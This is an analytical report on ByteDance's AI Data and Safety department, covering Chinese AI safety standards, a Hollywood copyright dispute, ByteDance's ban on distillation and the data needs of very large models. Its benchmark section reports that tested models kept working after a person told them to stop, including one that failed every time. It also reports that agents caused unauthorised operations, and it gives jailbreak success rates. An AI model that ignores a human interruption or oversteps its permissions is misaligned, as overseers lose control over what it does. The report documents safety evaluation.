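No published result measures the department's own work. The most detailed independent figures come from *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in February, four months before the merger began. The researchers, most of them at institutes in Beijing, tested 22 models, including Doubao-Seed-1.6 and Doubao-Seed-1.8. They asked the models for harmful content in six categories, such as privacy violations and help with crime, first directly and then with five jailbreak methods. They also tested how the models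 behaved as agents, which carry out tasks using software tools.

The table gives some of the results. In every column a lower figure is better.

| Model | Harmful answers, direct requests | Harmful answers, jailbreaks | Failures when a person interrupts | Harmful side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 0.67% | 3.93% | 13% | 20.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 2.00% | 4.60% | 17% | 11.3% |
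| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.00% | 0.27% | 2% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 2.33% | 3.53% | 100% | 2.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.00% | 2.40% | 5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.33% | 9.60% | 33% | 20.0% |

ByteDance's models did reasonably well on harmful content. They ranked eighth and tenth under jailbreaks among the 18 models in that part of the study. They were far ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 33% of jailbreak attempts succeeded, and a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 tuned for long reasoning, where 45% did. Doubao-Seed-1.8 was weakest on privacy, with a jailbreak success rate of 9.2%, and strongest on illegal and malicious use, with a rate of 0.8%.

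Doubao-Seed-1.8 gave harmful answers to direct requests three times as often as the older Doubao-Seed-1.6, but the difference could easily be chance. The scores for each category go up in steps of 2 percentage points, which suggests 50 requests per category and 300 in all. That would mean 6 harmful answers from Doubao-Seed-1.8 and 2 from Doubao-Seed-1.6. The gap under jailbreaks is also small.

The agent tests show more variation. To measure "safe interruptibility", Tong and colleagues gave models long tasks with a strong incentive to finish and checked whether they stopped when told to by a person. Doubao-Seed-1.8 failed 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 2% of the time, and GPT-5.2 failed every time. A separate test looked for harmful side effects, such as unauthorised operations or wasted resources, while a model worked with operating systems and databases. Doubao-Seed-1.8 scored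 11.3%, an improvement on its predecessor's 20%. A model's rank depends heavily on the test. Of the six models in the table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best at stopping and worst on side effects.

Scientific questions produced much higher failure rates. When the researchers asked directly for dangerous knowledge in fields such as biology and chemistry, the judge, another AI model, rated 25.7% of Doubao-Seed-1.6's answers as harmful. The rate was 8.9% for chemistry and 58.5% for pharmacy. But Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the safest models on ordinary harmful content, scored 24.8%, and most of the other models scored close to that. Because such different models scored nearly the same, the result may depend as much on the questions and the judge as on the models. The models differed more on jailbreaks. The Claude models resisted well, Doubao-Seed-1.6 was in the middle, and several others failed more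 than half the time.

A group led by Fudan University tested ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 and its image generator, Seedream 4.5, in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro…* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They argued that fragmented testing had made it hard to tell whether models were becoming safer as they became more capable. This is a particular problem for ByteDance, which builds models for text, images, video and speech, because a safeguard that works in one medium may fail in another.

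The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) gives ByteDance's own HealthBench scores for its later Seed2.0 models. HealthBench tests answers to health questions, which bear indirectly on safety because a poor answer about a symptom can hurt someone even when the request is innocent and the model breaks no content rule. Seed2.0 Lite scored 51.2, about the same as Gemini 3 Flash at 51.6 but well below GPT-5 mini at 62.5. The smaller Seed2.0 Mini scored 30.0. HealthBench mainly measures the quality of advice, so a high score wouldn't show that a model resists misuse.

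Separate tests check for the most dangerous abilities, such as helping someone with little expertise carry out the main steps of a biological attack. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared how eight AI companies tested for such abilities. The eight included three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) but not ByteDance.

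## Whether "safety" here means legal compliance

A company that offers a chatbot to the public in China has legal duties over both the model's training data and its answers. ByteDance may have put data and safety in one department because the same rules cover both, but no source reports this as its motive.

The Chinese wording makes it plausible that "safety" here means legal compliance. The department's name shares the word 安全 with the title of China's main technical standard for generative AI, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR). Translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly render the word as "safety" in the standard.

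"Safety" also covers political content. In a note on an earlier draft standard, *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET pointed out that the standard's definition of safety included censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. Safety staff at a Chinese company may therefore do work that few Western AI companies would call safety.

### The 2023 rules

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) set out the basic duties. Seven central government bodies issued the measures, including the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and they took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company that develops a model without offering it to that public is exempt.

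Under Article 7, providers must use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also work to make their training data more accurate, objective and diverse. Article 8 requires them to write clear annotation rules, train the people who label data, and spot-check the results.

Article 14 ties data to safety most directly, by requiring a provider that finds its service producing illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model through measures such as further training, and report the matter to the authorities. Article 19 lets inspectors ask where training data came from and what rules the annotators followed. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. If a provider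 refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious, the authorities can suspend the service.

The measures were still in use in 2026. The CAC announced that 48 new services had completed their filings in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). In May it announced 72 more for March and April.

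Labels on AI-generated content also became compulsory in September 2025. A monthly bulletin by the law firm Merits & Tree reported that rules for AI services that imitate people took effect in July 2026, and that the government planned to speed up work on a general AI law. On 26 November the National Data Administration published draft opinions on data for AI, Xinhua reported. They would encourage companies to pay for data and set up controls on the risks of AI companies' outputs. The draft covers both data supply and output risk, but it came out almost six months after ByteDance began its merger.

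*China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC, a Chinese regulator, sanctioned two ByteDance apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for labelling violations. A product team can fix a missing label without changing the training data, so this case gives ByteDance little reason to reorganise its data teams.

In September, the CAC said that Doubao and three rival chatbots had "tightened review of training and output content", according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). This is the closest to official evidence that ByteDance handles training and output content as one compliance problem. The CAC did not say which ByteDance staff did the reviewing.

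### How a company checks its training data

SAMR's standard, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these general duties into procedures. It took effect on 1 November 2025, together with standards on training data (GB/T 45652-2025) and annotation (GB/T 45674-2025). SAMR lists GB/T 45654-2025 as a recommended standard, which is what the "T" means. But according to its introduction, it supports filing, registration and testing, so a company that ignored it would probably have a harder time getting a chatbot approved. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts, given how fast Chinese companies compete and release models.

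The main standard lists 31 safety risks. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, such as inciting subversion or promoting violence, and nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial violations, including infringing intellectual property, and seven are harms to other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. For training data, "illegal and unhealthy information" mainly means content that poses any of the first 29 risks.

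Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or a supplier, a company must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy, the company may not collect from that source. It must sample again after collection, and if more than 5% of the collected content is illegal or unhealthy, it may not train on any data from the source.

Suppose ByteDance wants to buy 500,000 posts from an online forum (the figures here are invented). Staff read 1,000 posts and find a listed risk in 38 (3.8%), so the purchase can go ahead. When the posts arrive, staff read another 1,000 and find a listed risk in 56 (5.6%). ByteDance now has to leave out all 500,000, even though about 472,000 are probably harmless.

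The evidence for that decision is weak. A result of 5.6% from a sample of 1,000 is compatible with a true share between about 4.2% and 7%. The standard sets no minimum sample size for this check, so two careful companies could reach opposite decisions about the same forum.

A source that passes both checks still needs cleaning. The company has to filter all its training data with tools such as keyword lists, software classifiers and human spot checks. The standard then gives reference methods for testing the filtered data and the finished model:

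| What is tested | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items per medium | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data in each medium | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
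| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Data has to pass both tests. If ByteDance had 10 million pieces of text, reviewers might read 4,000 and reject 130, which gives a pass rate of 96.75%. Software might then check 1 million and reject 25,000, for a pass rate of 97.5%. The text would pass the first test but fail the second.

Companies also need to know where their training data came from, so they should keep the address of each web page they use and the contract for each dataset they buy. If a supplier can't vouch for the source, quality and safety of its data, the company may not use it. To use people's conversations with a chatbot, the company needs a record of their permission, and people should be able to reach the option to refuse in no more than four clicks. For post-training data written by another AI service, GB/T 45652 requires a record of the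 provider, the model version and the date.

Some requirements look impractical. Under GB/T 45652, each source should supply at least 1% of the data of its type. If every website counted as a source, a company could use no more than 100 websites for all its text in one language. The test method seems to apply the minimum only to open-source datasets, so the drafters probably meant something narrower.

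### Annotators and test questions

The annotation rules come close to describing part of the department's work. Annotators must take safety training and pass an assessment before they start. The person who labels an item may not review it. GB/T 45674 adds an arbitrator, who settles disagreements, and a supervisor, who checks the whole process.

Companies must write separate rules for ordinary annotation, which teaches a model to do tasks, and safety annotation, which teaches it to respond safely. In one of the standard's examples of safety annotation, a user asks how to download pirated software. In the sample answer, the model declines, explains that this is illegal in China, and suggests free and legal alternatives. ByteDance's safety analysts plan similar examples.

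GB/T 45674 recommends at least 200 safety examples for each of the 31 risks, or 6,200 in total. It also recommends that safety examples make up at least 3% of annotated data. A reviewer has to approve every safety example, and if more than 5% of them fail the final check, the company must discard the batch. The rule for ordinary annotation is stricter in one respect, because any illegal content found in a spot check voids the whole batch.

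To test the model, a company first builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it at least weekly. It also needs at least 2,000 test questions covering every risk, every language the service supports and every medium it generates. These should include at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the others. The company updates the questions monthly.

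Two further sets, each with at least 500 questions, test whether the model refuses at the right times. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains acceptable questions on subjects where a cautious model might refuse too often, such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and gender. If the minimum of 300 questions is sampled from each set, the model must refuse at least 285 of the questions it should refuse and no more than 15 of the acceptable ones. In the invented example of the fake bank messages, the retrained model refused 15% of harmless requests, three times the 5% limit.

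The 90% threshold for ordinary answers is lenient by comparison, because a model could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 test questions and still pass. Tong and colleagues measured harmful-answer rates of under 5% for both Doubao models they tested, even with jailbreaks. Their questions differed from the ones in this test, but the results suggest that this threshold alone would not require much safety work from ByteDance.

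The standard requires more than a single test. Safety must be one of the main measures of a model's quality during training. The standard suggests improving the model with the test questions, fine-tuning it on safety annotations, and testing it again after changes. A company must also repeat its safety assessment after every important update. ByteDance's advertisements for the department describe almost the same cycle.

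### The film studios' complaints

ByteDance's most public legal dispute over AI in 2026 was with Hollywood. It released Seedance 2.0 in February, and users were soon sharing videos of famous characters and actors, including one of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major studios, accused ByteDance of disregarding copyright law, according to TheWrap's *Disney Hits ByteDance With Cease-and-Desist*. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected to the unauthorised use of its members' voices and likenesses.

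Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 13 February that Disney had sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter. Disney accused the company of keeping a pirate library of characters from Marvel, Star Wars and other series, which Disney's lawyers called a virtual "smash-and-grab", according to The Decoder. Paramount Skydance also sent a letter, and Japan opened an investigation into possible infringement involving anime characters.

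ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and would strengthen its safeguards. IP Helpdesk (2026), a European Commission advice service, noted that ByteDance didn't say how, and the Motion Picture Association (MPA) asked for clearer measures that it could verify. On 20 February the MPA sent its own letter, alleging "pervasive and widespread infringement". Axios reported in *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) that this was the first such letter the association had sent to a major AI company.

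The two sides reached an agreement on 17 August. Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026) says it covers Seedance and the image generator Seedream. Chen (2026), in *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs*, describes it as a memorandum of understanding, which usually sets out intentions more than enforceable duties. Two days later, TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) reported new safeguards on Seedance. IT168, a Chinese technology site, wrote that the scope of any licensing, the oversight arrangements and the process for settling disputes remained unclear. The agreement calmed the dispute but did not publicly settle whether ByteDance had trained Seedance on the studios' films without permission.

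This dispute is a better argument than the labelling case for combining data and safety in one department. A video of a Marvel character may result from the footage ByteDance collected, the way it trained the model, or a product that accepts requests for the character by name. The Chinese standards list intellectual property infringement as one of 31 safety risks, and they require companies to filter infringing video out of their training data and put someone in charge of the issue. A department that buys film footage and also tests models could in principle address both the training data and the model's output.

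The timing is weak evidence that the studios' complaints caused the merger. The studios complained in February and ByteDance began merging the teams in June, but Global Data had been hiring for safety work since long before February. No source says that the department took part in the talks with the MPA or built the new safeguards. The Seedance product team could also block a character's name in users' requests without a data department.

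### What the rules would require anyway

Even if ByteDance wanted only to satisfy Chinese regulators, it would still need much of the department's known work: checking suppliers, writing annotation rules, training annotators, maintaining test questions and producing safety examples. It is therefore unsurprising that Global Data has compliance staff, and some of what ByteDance calls safety is very likely legal compliance.

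Other tasks go beyond what the standards require, such as organising attacks on the company's models with academics and outside testers, which one Global Data advertisement included. The standards do require accurate and useful data, but a company could check the minimum sample of 4,000 items without the more than 1,000 evaluators used for Seedance. Spending heavily on data for world models is also a commercial choice.

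The location of the jobs also makes it harder to read "safety" as legal compliance. The safety jobs with a listed workplace are in Singapore, and the Interim Measures don't apply to a service like Dola if ByteDance offers it only outside mainland China. The measures could still affect the Singapore team's work if ByteDance uses the same model for Doubao, because the origin of the training data would then matter wherever staff prepared it. But the analysts' policies also have to meet standards elsewhere, so Chinese law is at most one of several sets of rules they follow.

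The rules also let companies organise the work as they like. A clause in GB/T 45652 comes closest to prescribing a department. It recommends a safety management team for training data and a unit to supervise it, but assessors treat this as optional. The clause doesn't call for the same people to test finished models, and a supervisory unit might work better outside the department that produces the data. ByteDance could comply with separate data, safety and legal teams that shared their records.

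The strongest evidence against compliance as the main reason for the merger is that ByteDance left Seed's pretraining data staff out of it and gave them their own unit inside Seed that summer. The source checks, filters and sampling rules apply to pretraining data as much as to anything annotators write. If ByteDance had wanted a single department to answer to regulators for all its training data, it would have had good reason to move those staff there.

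## Whether refusing distillation explains the department

Some press coverage attributes the department to ByteDance's research strategy. ByteDance refuses to train its models on the answers of stronger models, a shortcut called distillation, so it has to buy or make more data. Cheng gives this refusal as one reason for ByteDance's heavy spending on data. Zimubang also linked the refusal to the reorganisation, arguing that a company committed to training its own models needs to organise data production at company level.

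### How distillation works

A language model predicts the next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. In classic distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to match the probabilities of a "teacher". At each position in a text, the training software calculates a loss, which shrinks as the student gets closer to the teacher:

L = −Σ p(i) log q(i)

p(i) is the probability the teacher gives to token i, q(i) is the probability the student gives it, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 8% and a third word 2%, while the student gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.74. If the student matched the teacher exactly, the loss would be 0.38, the lowest possible for these teacher probabilities.

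The student learns more from these figures than from a textbook sentence ending in "Canberra", because they also show that "Sydney" is a more likely mistake than the third word. Developers often use a setting called temperature to flatten both sets of probabilities first, so that the less likely tokens have more influence.

Companies that sell access to their best models generally don't give customers the full probabilities, but a rival can still collect the text. The rival sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers and trains the student on them as if people had written them. The formula then counts the teacher's chosen word as 100% likely and every other word as 0%. If the teacher wrote "Canberra" and the student gave that word a 50% probability, the student's loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69.

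In this simpler form, distillation is ordinary fine-tuning on examples written by a machine. The examples could come from a supplier, or from an annotator who pastes in a chatbot's answers to save time. A company that bans distillation therefore has to check its data as well as instruct its researchers.

### What Zhang and Liang said

Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, spoke against distillation at a meeting of all Seed staff in July 2026. The American technology site The Information first reported this in *ByteDance's Founder Rules Out Distillation on AI Models*. According to Yang's summary, the article's sources were two ByteDance employees. Zhang rarely spoke at Seed's meetings, and spoke at this one after other managers had explained the policy. He said ByteDance should give up some short-term gains for longer-term goals, but didn't specify the goals.

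Chinese outlets soon published accounts from their own sources. LatePost's *大力出奇迹”！报道：字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，争取领先位置* reported Zhang's argument that distillation copies abilities Anthropic's Claude already has, so Seed could get closer to Claude that way but would struggle to overtake it. Luo (罗, 2026), in *张一鸣：字节seed不会依赖AI蒸馏技术改进模型*, cited a person inside ByteDance. Reuters' *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation The Paper reports* relayed a similar account from the state-backed outlet The Paper. Luo and The Paper published almost the same sentence about "delayed gratification" on the same day, so they may share a source. Even so, Zhang's statement is better documented than the department's rank.

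Liang Rubo, the chief executive, took the same position at a company-wide meeting. Liang told staff that ByteDance would keep developing its own language models and accept falling behind for a while, National Business Daily reported.

LatePost, writing on 6 August, put the Seed meeting two weeks earlier, around 23 July, which fits Cheng's date of late July. Cheng dates Liang's speech to 5 August, but National Business Daily, Yicai and Zhidongxi's *曝字节训10亿参数大模型，或超Mythos 5，张一鸣、梁汝波先后发声* (2026) all give 6 August. The later date is more likely because Liang dismissed a report from "yesterday" that attributed the policy to outside pressure. This was probably The Information's story, which Chinese media were relaying on the morning of 6 August.

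Zhu Wenjia, who works on post-training, was the first named manager at Seed to explain the policy in public, in a speech on 3 December that STAR Market Daily printed. One of Zhu's two reasons was that distillation will become less useful, because future models may do more of their reasoning in internal numbers that people can't read, which would leave less for a student model to copy.

Zhu's more important reason was that distillation hides whether a team's own work is good. If Seed added several trillion tokens of another model's output in post-training, its model would improve quickly, but researchers could no longer tell how good the pretraining had been. Two versions pretrained on different data might end up with similar scores, so a data team couldn't use those scores to tell which data worked better.

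The technology site Leiphone made further arguments, some of them weaker. It warned that models trained repeatedly on AI-generated text lose rare knowledge, an effect called model collapse. But Zhu estimated that at least half of the pretraining data at leading laboratories is synthetic, so those laboratories have evidently found ways to use such text safely. Leiphone also argued that a student inherits the teacher's vocabulary, the set of pieces into which a model divides text. That can be a problem when a student copies the teacher's probabilities, but developers can choose any vocabulary for a student that trains on plain text. Leiphone's argument that a student inherits the teacher's preferences is more convincing, since a student can pick up habits about what to refuse along with the teacher's knowledge.

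### A rule from 2023

ByteDance's policy predates Zhang's speech. Pekingnology's *ByteDance's Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarises an account by the Chinese outlet Guixinren, which cites anonymous people familiar with the company's discussions. In early 2023, some ByteDance engineers used output from OpenAI's GPT models in research on a small model. ByteDance began checking such use in April, and its model team then banned GPT-generated material from training data. It later measured how closely a sample of its own models' answers resembled GPT's, partly to find out whether annotators had secretly used GPT.

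That December, The Verge reported that ByteDance was using OpenAI's technology to train its own chatbot, in breach of OpenAI's terms, and OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account (Fortune, 2024). ByteDance replied that it had used GPT-generated data for annotation early in the project and removed it from its training data around mid-2023. It also said it had a licence from Microsoft to use GPT.

According to both ByteDance's reply and Guixinren's account, some staff used GPT output early in 2023. Their dates are compatible, since a team could ban new material in April and take a few more months to remove the old. The Verge's story is harder to reconcile with these accounts because it described the practice as continuing. An executive at another large Chinese company told Leiphone that ByteDance distilled at first and stopped after Zhang had second thoughts.

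36Kr's statement that Seed has refused to distil since its founding could therefore be true of the top-level department, which 36Kr dates to the end of 2023, but not of the team that was experimenting at the start of that year.

According to Guixinren, Seed reopened the question three times. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, some researchers proposed adding answers from closed American models to Seed's training data. The idea gained support around the end of 2025, when American laboratories were installing Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies could not buy. The researchers argued that better data could make up for weaker chips. Management refused both times.

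The last debate came after Moonshot AI, a much smaller Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. This time researchers proposed a compromise in which Seed would distill only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That would avoid fake accounts and most of the legal risk. Zhang rejected that too, and Seed then explicitly banned distilling open-weight models, including K3. Yicai reported that Seed looks for unusual use of outside models and filters open-model output out of its data.

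The ban has limits. Guixinren's sources said that Seed is allowed to distil its own models. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming says ByteDance's Seed team won't rely on AI distillation* (2026) also cautioned that nobody had reported a companywide ban on every form of distillation. Seed's coding research shows how hard it is to tell what counts as distillation. Its researchers trained a code filter on a DeepSeek model's grades, so the filter was in effect distilled from that model, although the coding model never had to imitate the grades. Seed apparently had no explicit rule against using open-weight models this way until after the July 2026 meeting.

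### Accusations from the United States

Distillation became a diplomatic dispute in 2026. Anthropic alleged that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*. Anthropic also accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts, but it has not accused ByteDance. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned in July that Chinese companies could face sanctions.

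Even these alleged campaigns would have produced far fewer tokens than Zhu described. If each of Alibaba's exchanges had produced 10,000 tokens, a generous assumption, the total would be 288 billion, less than a tenth of 3 trillion. A company that wanted trillions of tokens could get them much more easily by running an open-weight model on its own servers. The compromise that Zhang rejected would therefore have given Seed a very large source of training data.

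Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended distillation in an essay on 10 August. Zimubang reports that he wanted to protect the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe, and objected to treating learning from another model's outputs as simply harmful. His argument answers only part of Anthropic's complaint, because a person could accept that principle and still object to fraudulent accounts. It also doesn't contradict Zhang because, as Zimubang points out, Zuckerberg was discussing what companies should be allowed to do, while ByteDance was deciding what to do itself.

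Accounts of ByteDance's motives differ. The Information cited people close to the company who said its history with the US government over TikTok was one reason for the policy. Liang called it a guess that outside pressure was responsible, and said ByteDance wanted its teams to build a solid technical foundation. Guixinren's sources said TikTok's future had "almost zero" influence.

The Next Web argues that a rule from 2023 can't have been a response to sanctions that nobody threatened until 2026. That is correct, but TikTok was already under heavy political pressure in the United States in 2023, and OpenAI's terms already prohibited using its output to build competing models. ByteDance could also have adopted the rule for one reason and kept it for another, and the public evidence doesn't establish what its reasons were.

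### Whether the refusal led to the merger

The speeches can't have caused the merger, because Zhang spoke in late July and Liang in August. ByteDance was advertising a job under the name AI Data and Safety by early May, and it began integrating the teams in June, according to 36Kr's sources. The older ban could have contributed, but it was already about three years old, so it doesn't explain why ByteDance reorganised its data teams in 2026.

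The debate around the end of 2025 fits the dates better. Support for distillation was growing inside Seed, and managers who refused it had good reason to offer researchers another source of data. ByteDance had a large budget for coding and world-model data by the start of 2026, and the department's name was in use a few months later. It is plausible that refusing distillation led ByteDance to create the department, but no source reports that it did.

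The refusal probably increased demand for some kinds of data. Seed's researchers wanted to take reasoning steps, code and examples of tool use from stronger models. Without that data, ByteDance has to pay programmers and other experts, build practice environments or generate examples with its own weaker models. Employees told The Information that the refusal was one reason ByteDance's language models trailed those of other Chinese laboratories. In early August, Seed 2.1 Pro ranked 21st on a leaderboard by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Leiphone, while Kimi K3 Max was second.

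The argument works less well for video. Seedance 2.0 was in the lead, so ByteDance had no clearly better video model to distill, but it used a very large team to evaluate Seedance's data anyway. Distillation would not have replaced much of that team's work.

Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of the largest known distillation campaign, has raised its budget for buying data. If that accusation is true, a company can distil and still want to buy more data. ByteDance's refusal to distil may increase its need for data, but it would probably have spent heavily on data anyway.

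Even if ByteDance needed more data, it didn't have to merge its data teams, because it could have given each team more money. A general effort to concentrate resources explains the merger at least as well. LatePost reported that Zhang wanted to combine the resources of Doubao, Feishu and the cloud business Volcano Engine to gain an advantage in computing power and data. Senior managers were also pushing Seed to stop running rival teams on the same problem and to divide up overlapping work. In August, 36Kr described the data teams as still competing, so this push may not have reached them.

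### A model of up to 10 trillion parameters

ByteDance's plans for a much larger model are another possible reason to reorganise data. On 7 August the Financial Times reported that the company was training a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters, more than three times the size of Kimi K3, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale* (2026). Phoenix Technology's *外媒：字节跳动训练10万亿参数超大模型 堪比Anthropic最先进系统* (2026) reports that the newspaper's three sources said that the model was in pretraining, which usually takes three to six months, and that ByteDance would settle its exact size later.

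The evening before, LatePost had reported more cautiously that ByteDance was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters and might never release it. "More than 5 trillion" could mean 10 trillion, but discussing a model is different from training one. ByteDance had not responded when Zhidongxi compared the two reports, and on 20 August TechNode still described the plan as at an early stage. Zhu said in December that Seed's next model would be larger but gave no figure.

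This explanation also has a timing problem, because no source dates a decision on the plan as early as June, when the merger began. Managers may have been considering the plan by then, since LatePost traced it partly to Seed's disappointing first half of 2026.

Zhu said that training a model that large makes sense only with much more high-quality data, which is why Seed had put so much work into building data pipelines and buying data legally. Zhu presented the experience gained from this work as a foundation for developing models independently. In the only public explanation from a Seed manager, then, the immediate reason for the data work is model size. 36Kr's list of 25 points from the speech doesn't mention AI Data and Safety.

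### How much text such a model would need

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, studied how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more training text. They found that model size and training text should grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. As a first estimate, a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 200 trillion tokens by this rule.

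Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The model would need two-thirds of the central estimate. No company could easily collect that much, because the stock covers every language and includes text that its owners may not want to share.

The Chinchilla rule is now mostly of historical interest, because it minimises training compute but leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A company with many users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because each answer takes less compute. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

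The rule also comes from models that use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a small part of the network. If ByteDance's model had 10 trillion parameters but used only 500 billion (an invented figure) for each token, applying the rule only to the parameters in use would give 10 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the first estimate.

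In practice, developers train such models on much more data. TMTPost's *Ant Group Unveils World's Latest Trillion-Parameter Open-Source Language Model* reports that Ling-1T was trained on more than 20 trillion tokens. It uses about 50 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, so it had at least 400 training tokens for each parameter in use. The same ratio would bring ByteDance's hypothetical model back to 200 trillion tokens.

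| Assumption | Training tokens | Share of Epoch AI's central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion parameters, all in use, 20 tokens each | 100 trillion | 33% |
| 10 trillion parameters, all in use, 20 tokens each | 200 trillion | 67% |
| 500 billion of 10 trillion in use, 20 tokens each | 10 trillion | 3% |
| 500 billion of 10 trillion in use, 400 tokens each | 200 trillion | 67% |

The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor guide to how much text ByteDance needs. Zhu gave a more useful estimate, based on industry guesses, that the leading laboratories may pretrain on nearly 200 trillion tokens, several times as many as Chinese companies use. If half of those are synthetic, the other 100 trillion would be a third of Epoch AI's central estimate, or less if some of those tokens come from private text.

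Producing 100 trillion usable tokens of synthetic data may require generating about 1,000 trillion, because only some of the output is good enough, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts*. Generating and sorting that many tokens takes a great deal of computing power and reliable automatic filters, since annotators could read only a tiny sample.

Seed's own researchers probably do this kind of work. LatePost identified Shen Ke, who leads data for pretraining Seed's language models, as a partner in the large-model project. The plan therefore explains Seed's Pretrain Data unit better than AI Data and Safety, though Seed may still need the department to buy text that isn't public.

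## Whether managers or researchers should run training data

On 13 August 2026, two days after the news of the department, Zimubang objected that ByteDance had raised data to the same rank as Seed but had, for the second time in a row, put a manager in charge of it instead of a model researcher. Both managers, Fu Yue and Wang Yinglei, had risen through operations and platform rules at TikTok. Zimubang gave arguments for both kinds of leader and left open whether ByteDance could keep its data work large and specialised while also keeping it close enough to research.

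### The case for a manager

Zimubang argues that a manager can be neutral. The department works for teams that build language, video, coding and world models, which need very different data. A scientist would probably come from one of those fields and might favour it, or colleagues might suspect them of favouring it.

If the budget covers either street footage for a world model or legal case files for a language model, a manager with no stake in either can be fair but may not know which purchase would improve a model more. That is a research judgement, so the manager would have to rely on someone like Wu Yonghui or on each project's estimated return.

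The department's size is a better argument for putting managers in charge. Zimubang argues that data production becomes primarily an organisational problem when it involves about a thousand staff, a budget of more than $10 million, and purchasing, inspection, copyright and compliance. Platform work also resembles annotation, in that both involve writing a rule, training many people to apply it in the same way, checking samples of their work and settling disagreements. Few model researchers have done this with a large workforce.

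A separate department also keeps suppliers and annotators in one place when the research groups change. In June, DoNews reported that Zhou Chang, who led Seed's multimodal work, was also taking over its robotics team. By August, some of Zhou's vision-language research had moved to the language-model group, according to Leiphone's *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？* (2026). If each research leader had managed the data staff for their field, some of those staff and their contracts would probably have moved as well. But AI Data and Safety wasn't very stable either, since it changed its own leader that same month.

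### The case for researchers

Model teams can't always write down what they need. Zimubang argues that they can no longer turn questions such as which weakness to fix next, or why the last batch of data worked, into written orders for another team.

In a hypothetical case, a team notices that its AI agent gives up on long spreadsheet tasks and orders 5,000 examples of accountants completing such tasks. The agent gives up because it can't recover from its own mistakes, but the accountants are skilled and make almost none, so their examples teach it little about recovery. A researcher who had read the failed attempts might have asked for records of people making and correcting mistakes. One who labelled the first 50 examples might at least have noticed the problem before the rest arrived.

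In June 2026, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that even a pure coding agent needs far more than coding data, according to the machine-translated transcript published as Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent's AI Journey*. It also needs examples of conversation, search, reasoning and following instructions. Choosing the mixture takes "a real taste for it", which is hard to put into a purchasing specification.

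Speed also matters because data that is scarce today may be worth much less in six months. Every handover between the person who finds a fault and the person who orders the data adds delay. Zimubang adds that even a cheap dataset delivered on time is of little use if it doesn't address the model's real weakness.

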